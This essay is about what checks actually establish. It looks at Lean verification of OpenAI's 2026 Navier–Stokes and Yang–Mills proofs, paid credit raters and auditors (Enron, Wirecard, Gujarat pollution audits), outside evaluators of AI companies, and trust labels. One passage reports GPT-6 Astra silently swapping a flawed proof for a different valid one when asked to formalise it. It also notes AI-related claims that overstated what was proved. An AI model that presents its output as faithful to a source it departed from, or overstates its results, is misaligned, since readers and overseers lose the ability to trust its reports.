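Lean also lets an author add axioms, statements accepted without proof, and has a placeholder for proofs not yet written. Anyone can use Lean to list both, but deciding whether an axiom is reasonable takes someone who knows the subject.

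A Lean file with no added axioms and no placeholders still needs careful reading. In July 2025 Washburn (2025), in *New Member*, asked other Lean users for comments on 9,250 lines of such code. The final theorem was named after the Yang–Mills problem, a famous question in mathematical physics, but he had built the code on a theory of his own. A reader would have had to work through his definitions to find out whether the theorem concerned the Yang–Mills problem that physicists mean.

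SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on ten earlier results from OpenAI. It noted that a Lean certificate removes the need to trust the AI model, but that a mathematician must still confirm that each formal statement matches the open problem.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and engineers and weather forecasters use them. Nobody knew whether speeds in a smooth flow that obeys them could grow without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars.

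OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced on 8 September 2026 that such a breakdown can happen. About 10,000 AI agents running on an unreleased model had found a proof in 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra, a different OpenAI model, then took another 17 hours to write and verify the Lean version. The solution is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches, speeding up as it shrinks, while its total energy stays finite.

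A smooth outside force acts on this fluid. The official problem description allows such a force in statements C and D, which OpenAI said it had proved. Statements A and B, which would have settled the question the other way, concern fluids with no outside force, so the theorem leaves open whether a fluid can break down without one. OpenAI mentioned the force and said it did not intend to claim the prize, but someone who read only the headlines could easily miss both points.

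The company published a 166-page paper along with the code. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, said it had been very difficult to get any understanding from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said that the Lean code compiled, so mathematicians seemed to agree that the result was correct. A reporter concluded in The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* that anyone could check a Lean proof by machine, which "removes the need to take the company's word for the mathematics".

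So people believed the result because of the code, but the argument they could read was in the paper. OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler* describes the code as a formalization of "the results presented in" the paper, which a reader might reasonably take to mean that Lean had confirmed the paper.

On 6 October three mathematicians showed that it had not. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, began with a school-level example. The theorem is that

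*p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1

is never negative when *x* is −1 or more. Their deliberately bad proof says that *p*(*x*) = (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² and that neither factor is negative in this range. Both statements are false. At *x* = 0 the polynomial equals 1, but the product equals −1, because *x* − 1 is negative there. The correct factors are (*x* − 1)² and (*x* + 1), and with these the theorem is easy, since a square is never negative. When a user gave GPT-6 Astra the bad proof and asked for that argument in Lean, the model returned a correct proof with the right factors. The code compiled, so a person who heard only that Lean had verified the proof would have believed in a wrong argument.

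The same thing can happen to a sound argument. In another of their examples, the model replaced a correct proof about matrices with a shorter correct one.

This follows from how an AI system does the job. It starts with a formal statement and a written proof, writes code, and revises it until it compiles. The process stops when the code proves the statement, whether or not the reasoning resembles the original. If the written proof contains a real mistake, a faithful translation cannot compile, so the system can succeed only by finding a different proof.

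Bastounis and colleagues then compared OpenAI's paper with its code. At one point the paper has to recover a function from its rate of change in a fixed direction. Call the known rate of change *F* and the recovered function *N*⁻¹*F*. Write ‖*G*‖ᵣ for the largest size that a function *G*, or any of its derivatives up to order *r*, ever reaches. The paper and the code bound the recovered function as follows, where *C*ₘ and *K*ₘ are constants:

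paper: ‖*N*⁻¹*F*‖ₘ ≤ *C*ₘ ‖*F*‖ₘ₊₄

Lean code: ‖*N*⁻¹*F*‖ₘ ≤ *K*ₘ ‖*F*‖ₘ₊₅

The paper's bound therefore requires control of four more derivatives of *F* than it gives for the solution, and the code's bound requires five. The paper's bound is stronger because it assumes less about *F*. Both arguments add up an infinite series, but the terms shrink like the inverse third power of the frequency in the paper and the inverse fourth power in the code, and the extra power requires an extra derivative. Lean has confirmed only the bound with five derivatives, though the bound with four may well be true.

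Another mismatch is in the step that shows two solutions are the same. The paper bounds the effect of the pressure using one measure of how far the two velocities differ. The code's bound also depends on how steeply that difference varies, and comes from a substantially different argument. Bastounis and colleagues found the two bounds hard to compare.

They did this checking by hand, which they call delicate and highly time-consuming. They also asked GPT-6 Astra, the model that had produced the Lean version, to look for discrepancies in the lemma about derivatives, and it reported the mismatch in under four minutes. This is compatible with their theorem that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem, the task of predicting whether any given program will ever stop, which no program can do in every case. The theorem covers all possible texts, so it implies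 that no program can be right about every comparison, but a person or a program can still compare one lemma with one block of code.

Bastounis and colleagues say they make no claim about whether the written proof is correct. They say that the code shows the theorem is true, but that the paper needs the same scrutiny as any other. Hansen thinks the code does solve the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI answered that its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

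How much this matters to a layperson depends on what she wants to rely on. If she wants to know whether the equations can break down under a smooth force, she has good reason to think they can, provided competent people have compared the formal statement with the official one. But Lean gives no support to a physicist who uses the four-derivative bound in his own work.

### The Yang–Mills proof

Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Its predictions match experiments extremely well, but mathematicians want a proof that the theory "exists", meaning that its equations define a consistent theory without any approximation. Another Millennium Prize Problem asks for this proof and for a proof that the theory has a "mass gap", which rules out massless particles.

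On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof of existence, along with proofs for the theory of the strong nuclear force and for what it called "a unified completion of the Standard Model of particle physics". Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that the company published that day's mathematics and computer science results but left the release of the physics material to a committee of five physicists it had convened, chaired by David Gross. For the next two weeks, specialists outside the committee could not check the physics claims and were in the same position as laypeople.

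On 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were checking whether the definitions and problem statements in the Lean code matched the standard ones, and whether the code matched the written argument. A week later they said they were satisfied and published about a million lines of code. They withheld the 1,147-page written proof, which, according to Mint, they said they "do not claim to fully understand".

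In their fourth statement, on 25 November, Douglas and colleagues wrote that the hard question for a problem like this is whether the theorem proved is the one announced, because a computer can verify that the formal proof is valid. They reported that the theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory constructed is Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote its own stronger tests, and the submission passed them.

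A month earlier, a commenter on the blog post *Secret Unified Physics Slop* had described this danger. Someone might construct a theory that satisfies the general requirements but is really a complicated construction of a free theory, in which particles never interact. The commenter hadn't seen any standard list of checks for whether a construction really is Yang–Mills theory. If the committee had relied on the code compiling, it would have accepted a theorem that fell short of the claim.

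Douglas and colleagues also used this experience to defend the delay. They thought they should follow a policy they could apply to anyone, and that a group in their position should hold material for a short, fixed period, then release it with an account of what it does and doesn't establish. They compared this to the preprint server arXiv, whose moderators hold papers for a few days. But they accepted that the group applying such a policy shouldn't also set it. They therefore released everything else they had, marked each item as unassessed, and listed the problems they knew of.

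Peter Woit, who wrote the blog post and teaches mathematics at Columbia University, thought that OpenAI had claimed more than it had proved. Physicists approximate space and time with a grid and then make the grid finer. A mathematician can sometimes show that a sequence of these approximations approaches some limit without learning much about the limit. The official description of the prize problem, by Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten, doesn't accept this as a proof of existence unless other arguments establish the limit's properties, such as the mass gap. Woit said that OpenAI's proof was of exactly the kind the description excludes. When the committee released the rest, he added that the supposed completion of the Standard Model lacked a Higgs field, which gives other particles their mass.

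On the first point, the dispute is whether the committee's tests show enough about the limit. Jaffe, who co-wrote the official description, sits on the committee, and Mint reported that the committee judged the AI to have solved the existence part. That is some evidence against Woit. But the statement of 25 November claims only that the theory is Yang–Mills theory, and a theorem could show this without meeting the terms of the prize. The committee said that releasing the Standard Model material was not an endorsement of it, so the release does not count against Woit's criticism on that point.

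Woit's other complaint was that nobody could challenge the claim while the committee held the evidence and news outlets repeated what OpenAI had announced. He reported that a group of mathematicians OpenAI had formed to advise it on releasing results also called for immediate release. Woit's objection seems stronger than the committee's defence. When moderators hold a paper, they usually hold its title and abstract too, so the public doesn't hear the claim before experts can read the argument. Here OpenAI had already told the press. If the company had waited a month to announce the result, the committee could have done the same work and nobody would have had to take the claim on trust in the meantime.

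### Which gaps a computer can close

These cases involve three separate gaps between what Lean verified and what the public heard.

| Gap | What a computer can do | What a person still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Between the formal statement and the problem posed | Confirm that the code proves exactly this statement, and list the axioms it uses | Read the statement and its definitions, and compare them with the problem |
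| Between the formal proof and the written proof | Point out likely mismatches | Compare the two arguments, or rely on the code alone |
| Between the theorem and the press release | Very little | Explain what the theorem says and what it leaves out |

Software can help check that a formal statement matches the problem if someone writes the statement before seeing the proof. Lean users can do this with Comparator. Its instructions on Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, describe one file for the trusted statement and another that connects it to the submitted proof. OpenAI gave instructions for checking its Navier–Stokes code in this way. A prize committee could publish an official formal statement years in advance, so that mathematicians could argue about the definitions before anyone had a stake in the answer. This would be easier for Navier–Stokes, which the official description states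 in ordinary calculus, than for Yang–Mills, where the physicists had to devise some of their tests after receiving the submission.

More effort would help a layperson most if it went into reading the formal statement. Suppose, with invented figures, that she thinks a formal theorem is 99 per cent likely to be true and 80 per cent likely to match the claim in the press release. If the claim is false whenever the two differ, she should be about 79 per cent confident in it. Making the proof certain would raise this only to 80 per cent. An expert who read the definitions and raised the chance of a match to 95 per cent would raise her confidence to 94 per cent.

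The gap between the formal proof and the written one matters less to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, since she can ignore the paper. Mathematicians can't, because they read proofs to learn methods they can use elsewhere. Having an AI translate the code back into English wouldn't solve the problem either. Bastounis and colleagues point out that somebody would then have to check the new translation and compare its reasoning with the original.

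A formal proof doesn't cover everything that an announcement implies. Readers take "solved" to mean that nobody had solved the problem before, which Lean can't check. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős, according to SiliconANGLE. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website that lists these problems, replied that the model had found published solutions he hadn't known about. The committee made a similar but milder complaint that OpenAI's material on Yang–Mills didn't properly credit the earlier work on which the construction rests. Mint traces the techniques to Tadeusz Balaban's work in the 1980s and quotes Witten's guess that ten people like Balaban would have finished the job by the 1990s.

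## Whether paid checkers report what they find

OpenAI chose the physicists who judged its Yang–Mills proof, and they still reported that its first test theorem was too weak. Other companies choose checkers who depend on them for further work, and these checkers may prefer not to report bad news. The fourth premise, that the checker truthfully reports what she found, is therefore most doubtful when the person making the claim also pays for the check.

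The shopkeeper below the dam would probably not read an engineer's report herself. Like most people, she would rely on an intermediary who checks on behalf of others and reports a short verdict, as auditors do for company accounts and rating agencies do for bonds. She then needs to know how often the intermediary gives a false pass, a favourable verdict on a claim that is wrong.

A finding may pass through several people before it becomes a verdict. An inspector measures the water pressure under the dam, a manager at his firm writes the report, a partner signs it, and an official issues a certificate based on it. Each extra step makes bad news less likely to reach the town, as happens when a warning has to pass through a regulator and a newspaper.

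She might also ask why she should believe the inspector. A licensing board may check inspectors, but she can ask the same question about the board, and then about the ministry that appoints it. Her questions may never end, lead back to somebody already in the chain, or stop at an authority that nobody checks. None of these looks like a good basis for trust.

### Ratings that the seller pays for

A bond is a loan that investors can trade, and a credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely the borrower is to repay it. The highest rating is AAA. Investors once paid for ratings, but in the 1970s the main American agencies began to charge the companies and banks that issue the bonds.

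From about 2000, banks issued large numbers of bonds backed by home loans. A bank pooled thousands of mortgages and sold the rights to the repayments in slices, called tranches. If a pool holds 100 million dollars of mortgages and investors in the bottom 20 million take the first losses, investors in the top 80 million lose nothing until the pool has lost 20 million. A rating agency used a model to estimate the pool's losses and judged how large the bottom slices had to be for the top one to be rated AAA. Banks also combined lower slices from many pools, cut the collection into new slices, and had the agencies rate those. Banks called the result a collateralised debt obligation, or CDO, and its safety depended on the pools not failing together.

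Many buyers were professional investors but laypeople when it came to mortgages. Jim Callahan, who ran a company that served this market, said these buyers had never really had any history in the mortgage business. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to explain the 2007–2008 financial crisis, concluded that major firms and investors "blindly relied on credit rating agencies as their arbiters of risk".

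The commission's staff reported in *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis* that Moody's, one of the two largest agencies, rated 4.7 trillion dollars of mortgage securities and 736 billion of CDOs between 2000 and 2007. It gave AAA to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities, more than half of those it rated. By the commission's count, Moody's later downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, counted 36,346 tranches that Moody's downgraded in 2007 and 2008, nearly a third of them from AAA.

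A downgrade is a change of opinion and doesn't mean investors lost money. By the end of 2013, AAA securities backed by private home loans and issued up to 2008 had lost 2.3 per cent on average. That is a high loss for a rating meant to indicate almost no risk, but it is much lower than the downgrades would lead one to expect. Later issues did worse than earlier ones, except for the AAA slices of subprime pools, which held loans to risky borrowers.

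Issuers could also shop for ratings by asking several agencies for a preliminary opinion and hiring only the most generous. This produces undeserved ratings even if every agency is honest. Suppose each of three agencies would wrongly give a bad bond AAA 20 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A bank that can ask all three and publish one opinion would get AAA for that bond 49 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8³). An investor who sees only the published rating cannot tell whether the other agencies disagreed. Benmelech and Dlugosz found suggestive evidence of shopping in the CDO market, where tranches rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded, and to be downgraded severely.

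Government rules added to the demand for high ratings. Regulators let banks hold less capital against highly rated bonds and barred some funds from buying low-rated ones. Fund managers therefore had a use for an AAA rating whether or not they believed it, so agencies could keep selling ratings that careful investors had come to doubt.

### How much the payment matters

Bad models could have caused these failures even if the agencies had been completely honest. Testing the fourth premise requires evidence that an agency's own staff had better information than its published ratings reflected. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that Griffin and Tang found such evidence by comparing two teams at one agency. One team rated new CDOs and dealt with customers, and the other monitored the ratings afterwards.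 The monitoring team's judgements were more accurate, and the size of the difference between the teams predicted later downgrades.

Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and S&P did so in July 1974. While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave higher ratings than S&P. After S&P started charging them too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. A change in the economy can't explain this, because it would have affected Moody's ratings of the same bonds too. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating. The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, which saved an issuer about 51,000 dollars a year in interest.

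This is good evidence that payment changed the ratings, but it doesn't show that the higher ratings were wrong. An issuer who pays an agency may also give it more information. Later research on the same switch found that the more optimistic ratings predicted higher profits, and that the agencies paid by issuers became relatively better at predicting defaults. S&P may have been too harsh before 1974. The effect was also small, and it concerned ordinary companies that borrowed occasionally. By contrast, a few banks issued most of the mortgage securities of the 2000s, so each could threaten to take away a lot of business. Strobl and Xia found that ratings paid for by issuers differed more from those paid for by investors when the agency had more business to lose.

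Going back to having investors pay would not necessarily solve the problem. An investor who already owns a bond wants it to have a high rating, because a downgrade lowers its price. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) summarises research in which people acting as raters gave ratings that favoured their client's position, though less so when the rated company had sophisticated investors who would examine the rating.

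Reforms after the crisis did not change the basic arrangement. In 2008 the New York attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, got the rating agencies to charge for their opinions in advance, which made shopping for ratings more expensive, and the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 restricted the other services they could sell to the companies they rate. The Center for Public Integrity quotes Paul Kanjorski, a former congressman who wrote the part of the act on rating agencies, calling the change "minuscule".

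### Enron, Wirecard and the auditors

Auditors check a company's accounts and give an opinion on whether they are fair. The company usually chooses the auditor and always pays. In 2000 the American energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, 52 million dollars, more than half of it for work other than the audit. In February 2001 senior Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, given how aggressive its accounting was, and decided to keep it. They did not tell investors about their doubts. Enron went bankrupt that December. The rating agencies did no better, keeping favourable ratings on Enron until its last week, according to Brookings' *Credit rating agencies in the crosshairs*. Andersen had shredded Enron documents, and a jury convicted it of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but the firm had already collapsed.

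The German payments company Wirecard said that it earned much of its profit through partner companies in Asia, and that a trustee managed the accounts holding the money. The accounting firm EY approved Wirecard's financial statements for years. An auditor normally checks a company's bank balance by writing to the bank and asking how much is there. The Financial Times reported that for three years EY did not get this confirmation directly from the Singapore bank that supposedly held up to a billion euros, and relied instead on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard.

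People whom Wirecard wasn't paying to check its accounts raised the alarm. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, questioned the figures. Pav Gill, a lawyer in Wirecard's Singapore office, collected evidence of false accounting there, and Dan McCrum of the Financial Times published a series of articles. In early 2019 the German financial regulator responded by banning new bets against Wirecard's shares and filing a criminal complaint against journalists, including McCrum. That October, after another article, Wirecard hired a second accounting firm, KPMG, for a special audit. KPMG reported in April 2020 that it could not confirm that the Asian profits were real.

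By then Wirecard was claiming that the money had moved to two banks in the Philippines. In June 2020 both banks said that the balance documents were false. EY refused to approve the 2019 accounts, Wirecard admitted that 1.9 billion euros was missing, and within a week it filed for insolvency. In 2023 the German audit regulator fined EY 500,000 euros, barred it for two years from taking on new audits of public-interest companies, and fined five individual auditors.

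Enron's auditors had doubts and kept them from investors, which breaks the fourth premise. EY's main failure in the Singapore audits was to accept evidence from the party it was checking, so it didn't find the shortfall and had nothing to report. Investors got a false pass in both cases. The two failures may have a common cause, since an auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason both to withhold doubts and not to write to the bank.

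Inspections give some idea of how often audits are bad, which famous frauds don't show. After Enron, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect American auditors. In its 2024 inspections, the board found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinions in 39 per cent of the audits it examined, down from 46 per cent a year earlier. For the American firms of the four largest networks, the rate fell from 26 to 20 per cent. In Britain, the Financial Reporting Council reported in its 2023 and 2024 annual reviews that about a quarter of the audits it inspected at the largest firms needed more than limited improvements.

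These rates show that auditors often sign accounts after doing less work than an investor would assume. They are not estimates of how many accounts are wrong. Inspectors choose many of the audits because they look risky, and accounts can be right even if the auditor checked them badly.

Audit firms can also compromise the inspections. KPMG hired people from the American board, who passed on the board's confidential list of audits it was about to inspect. KPMG staff then went back over their files before the inspectors arrived. In 2019 the firm paid $50 million to settle charges that included this conduct.

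The 2002 act did not change who pays auditors. Three former chairmen of the American stock market regulator told Congress that companies should have to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt this. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no reform in force anywhere that fundamentally changed the incentives of outside auditors, and they tested such a reform themselves.

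### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its most polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the air and wastewater, and report to the state regulator.

The safeguards were strong on paper. Audit teams needed degrees in relevant subjects and had to renew their certificates every two years. A team could audit no more than fifteen factories a year, and a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row. The regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. Yet regulators, auditors and factories all told Duflo and colleagues that the reports were unreliable. A proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees, but factories reported paying 24,000 on average. Some auditors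 had probably stopped taking all the readings.

In 2009 the researchers and the regulator randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a new system, which ran for two years. It had four parts:

1. The researchers chose each factory's auditor by lottery.
2. A central fund paid every auditor the same fee, 45,000 rupees, which was enough to cover the work.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the engineers would repeat.
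4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings were closest to the repeat readings got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the last quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the engineers also took surprise readings at factories still under the old system. For particulates, a common air pollutant, auditors reported 93 per cent of these factories as within the legal limit, including 73 per cent just below it. The engineers found 59 per cent of the factories over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as legal. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to do so.

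The published averages also allow a rough estimate of how far an auditor's report could be trusted. The last two rows of the table assume that auditors never reported a legal reading as illegal.

| | Factory chooses and pays | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to the engineers | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Chance that an auditor reported an illegal reading as illegal | 35% | 86% |
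| Chance that a reading reported as legal was legal | 66% | 92% |

For a resident who knew nothing else about a factory, a favourable audit under the old system raised the chance that a reading was legal from 56 to only 66 per cent. Under the new system, it raised the chance from 62 to 92 per cent. These figures don't distinguish auditors who measured a violation and hid it from auditors who never measured. When a factory can buy the verdict, the auditor can save money by not measuring, so the first premise may fail along with the fourth.

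The evidence is against the explanation that the new system attracted more honest auditors. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution when the lottery had chosen them and the fund was paying.

The factories also polluted less, presumably because they expected the regulator to learn the truth. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at factories in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by the four economists' own research network, J-PAL, puts the fall at 28 per cent. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest factories made nearly all the reductions, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Part of the average difference comes from a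 few factories under the old system with extremely high readings. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme values, the difference shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, which chance would still not easily explain.

The experiment tested the four parts as a package, so it can't show which one mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that this pay had its own effect, but the evidence is weaker because every auditor in the new system started on it at the same time. Duflo and colleagues think some parts would do little alone. An auditor on a fixed fee could still take a bribe if nobody repeated his readings, and if factories could choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring an auditor business.

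Two years is a short time, and auditors may find ways around a system they expect to last. In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment statewide, with software choosing the auditor so that neither factories nor officials can. J-PAL describes the change but doesn't measure whether reports across the state became more accurate.

### How the regress can stop

The college engineers in the Gujarat system could also lie, so the shopkeeper's question applies to them too. But they did not have to be completely trustworthy for the auditors to behave better.

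Suppose an auditor gains *b* from a false report, perhaps a bribe or the promise of future work, and loses *L* if someone exposes it. The chance that an engineer repeats the reading is 0.2, and *h* is the chance that the engineer then measures correctly and reports honestly. Lying doesn't pay if

0.2 × *h* × *L* > *b*.

The penalty has to be more than five times the gain if the engineers are always honest and accurate, and more than ten times the gain if they are honest and accurate only half the time. A larger penalty or more frequent checks can therefore make up for a less reliable second check. Nobody at the top has to be perfectly trustworthy, and auditors could even repeat one another's readings in a circle.

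The argument does not work if *h* is zero. If every engineer takes bribes, or the auditors in a circle all agree to cover for one another, no penalty is large enough. So people still need some reason to think the second checkers are sometimes honest. They had a fairly good reason in Gujarat, because the colleges could never audit these factories themselves, so the factories had no future business to offer them. Paying auditors for agreeing with the second reading also rewards them for matching the engineer when the engineer is wrong.

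Someone also has to run the lottery, hold the money and apply the penalties. In Gujarat the researchers and the regulator did this, so the system still relied on authority. But a layperson can judge these tasks much more easily than a particulate reading. She can understand that a factory didn't choose its auditor, and she can compare two numbers for the same chimney without knowing how to measure either. If the residents below the dam wanted a trustworthy inspection, they could ask the company to pay into a fund, draw an engineer by lot, and have a second one repeat some of the pressure readings unannounced.

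### Outside evaluators of AI companies

Governments and AI companies are now deciding how outsiders should check whether powerful AI systems are safe. The public can't test these systems, and most outside researchers lack access to them before release. So people have to rely on intermediaries, and, as in Gujarat, it matters who chooses the checker, who pays, and who repeats the checks.

In 2025 California legislators considered SB 813. As first drafted, the bill would have the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI systems, and a certificate would give the developer a defence if someone sued over harm the system had caused. The attorney general could withdraw approval from a bad certifier, which is a second check. But if there were several certifiers, a developer could apply to the most lenient, as issuers did with credit ratings. The legal protection would also make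 a certificate worth having even if nobody believed it, as banking rules once did for AAA ratings.

AB 1405, as introduced, would require auditors to enrol with a state agency, to which the public could report misconduct. This would help a layperson find out whether an auditor had a bad record. Gujarat already had similar measures, in the form of certificates and the threat of being struck off. The bill would not by itself change who hires the auditor or have anyone repeat the tests.

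On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord on powerful AI. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company that dislikes its auditor's findings could replace the auditor or leave the accord without breaking the law. An overseer could limit this in practice by choosing the auditors or ordering repeat tests, but only with the companies' consent.

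Two of the companies had already gone further on access. Earlier that month Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies embed outside evaluators, and he committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to match it. Evaluators who work inside a company can see systems before release and may notice things that a visitor would miss, so they should be more likely to find faults, but the arrangement may do less to make them report what they find. They depend on the company for access, and working beside its staff every day may lead them to share the staff's view of the risks. A company that wanted outsiders to believe its evaluators could let someone else choose them, pay them through a common fund, and agree in advance that they may publish unfavourable findings without its approval.

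Repeating the tests on an AI system would be harder than in Gujarat, where engineers could return to the same chimney within days and compare their reading with a fixed legal limit. A company may change an AI system every few weeks, so it would have to preserve the exact version that the first evaluators tested. Qualified evaluators are also few and may have worked for several of the companies, so a lottery would have fewer independent people to draw from. A second team could rerun automated tests and compare the scores, but it could not so easily repeat a judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable, because there is no agreed limit to compare it with.

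## How laypeople can tell that a check took place

Suppose the engineer from the next valley works through the dam company's file and honestly reports no fault, and the company prints "independently checked" on its leaflet. The company could have printed the same words after paying a retired employee to skim a summary. The shopkeeper may therefore be unable to tell a thorough check from a poor one, or from no check at all. This puts the fifth premise, that the report reaches her in a form she can tell from a fake, in doubt even if nobody forges anything.

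### Used cars and published research

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) describes what happens when buyers can't see quality. The owner of a used car knows whether it is a bad one, a "lemon", but a buyer doesn't. Good and bad cars therefore sell at the same price, which reflects the average car. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so the average quality of the cars for sale falls, and then the price does too.

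In Akerlof's model, nobody trades. Suppose the cars are worth between nothing and 2,000 dollars to their owners, evenly spread, and 50 percent more to a buyer. At a price of 1,000 dollars, owners offer only the cars they value at less than that. Those cars are worth 500 dollars on average to their owners and 750 to a buyer, so no buyer will pay 1,000. If the price drops to 750, owners withdraw the cars they value above that, and the rest are worth only about 560 on average to a buyer. At any price, the cars on sale are worth, on average, at most three quarters of that price to a buyer.

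In *Quality Uncertainty Erodes Trust in Science*, the psychologist Vazire (2017) compared readers of research to buyers who can't judge a product's quality. If a paper leaves out details of its design, data and analysis, readers can't judge how strong it is. She blamed journals that value a manuscript's appeal over the robustness of its claims, and proposed more transparency.

The argument also applies to checking. Suppose half of all dam companies pay for a proper check, and 95 per cent of their safety claims are true, compared with 55 per cent for the rest. Someone who can't tell the two groups apart should think each claim is 75 per cent likely to be true. Companies that pay for a check are then trusted no more than those that don't, so some will stop paying, and the share of true claims will fall towards 55 per cent.

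Akerlof listed several remedies, including guarantees, brand names and licences. A guarantee is of little use to a town after a flood has destroyed it, and a brand name works because dissatisfied customers can stop buying, which people who live below a dam can't do. The shopkeeper needs something closer to a licence, a mark that someone gives only to sound dams.

### What a label is worth

A label here means any mark that a claim has passed a check, such as a badge, a grade or the words "peer reviewed". As with a second engineer's agreement, its worth depends on how often true claims get it compared with false ones:

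odds that the claim is true, given the label = odds before × P(label | true) / P(label | false).

Suppose the shopkeeper thinks a claim is 50 per cent likely to be true. If a checker gives its label to 95 per cent of true claims and 70 per cent of false ones, the ratio of these rates is 1.36, and the label should raise her confidence to about 58 per cent. If a checker passes every claim, the ratio is one, and its label should not change her confidence, however well qualified its staff are.

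| True claims that get the label | False claims that get the label | Probability of truth with the label | Probability of truth if the checker refuses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 70% | 58% | 14% |
| 95% | 35% | 73% | 7% |
| 95% | 5% | 95% | 5% |

A lenient checker's refusal is strong evidence, even though its approval is weak evidence. But laypeople rarely see refusals, because companies don't advertise failed checks. A missing label may mean only that the company never applied for one.

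She will seldom know both rates, because that takes knowing which claims were false. The checker's overall pass rate is easier to find, and it sets a limit:

P(true | label) ≤ P(true) / P(label).

A high pass rate can limit how much a checker's label raises the likelihood that a claim is true. If half of the claims a checker sees are true and it passes 90 per cent of them all, at most 50 of every 90 labelled claims, or about 56 per cent, can be true, even if every claim it refuses is false. A high pass rate is less of a concern if companies with doubtful claims don't submit them, since more of the claims the checker sees are then true.

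The study by Thinh and colleagues allows a rough estimate of how reliable one real label is. Their browser extension includes an automatic checker that marks claims in an article as verified or misleading. It agreed with the researchers on nearly all the sound claims. Of its 29 verdicts on misleading claims, only 12 were right, and most of the other 17 were "verified". If all 17 were, a reader who thought a claim 50 per cent likely to be sound should raise that to about 63 per cent on seeing "verified". The participants did little better by their own judgement, with 15 of 29 right.

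### Labels now in use

A more useful leaflet would name the engineer and who paid her, list what she examined and what information she took from the company, and give the date and her result. A resident who has her name can ask her whether she did the work. The leaflet would also state how often she had found serious faults, for example in 6 of the last 40 files she examined. This figure matters because of the limit above, but checkers hardly ever publish it.

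Jamieson, McNutt and colleagues (2019), in *Signaling the trustworthiness of science*, proposed five criteria for a strong signal: its message is unambiguous, readers can't miss it or mistake what it refers to, it is hard to counterfeit, it comes from a trustworthy source with no stake in the matter, and it suits its audience. These criteria are sensible, but none concerns how often work fails to earn the signal, so a badge that every applicant gets could meet at least four of the five.

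The most familiar label in science is "peer reviewed". Jamieson and colleagues report a telephone survey of 1,253 American adults in which 55 per cent said that publication in a peer-reviewed journal mattered when they decided whether to believe a finding. But some journals falsely claim to review papers, and no independent body certifies the process. Readers can't tell from the label who the reviewers were or what they looked at.

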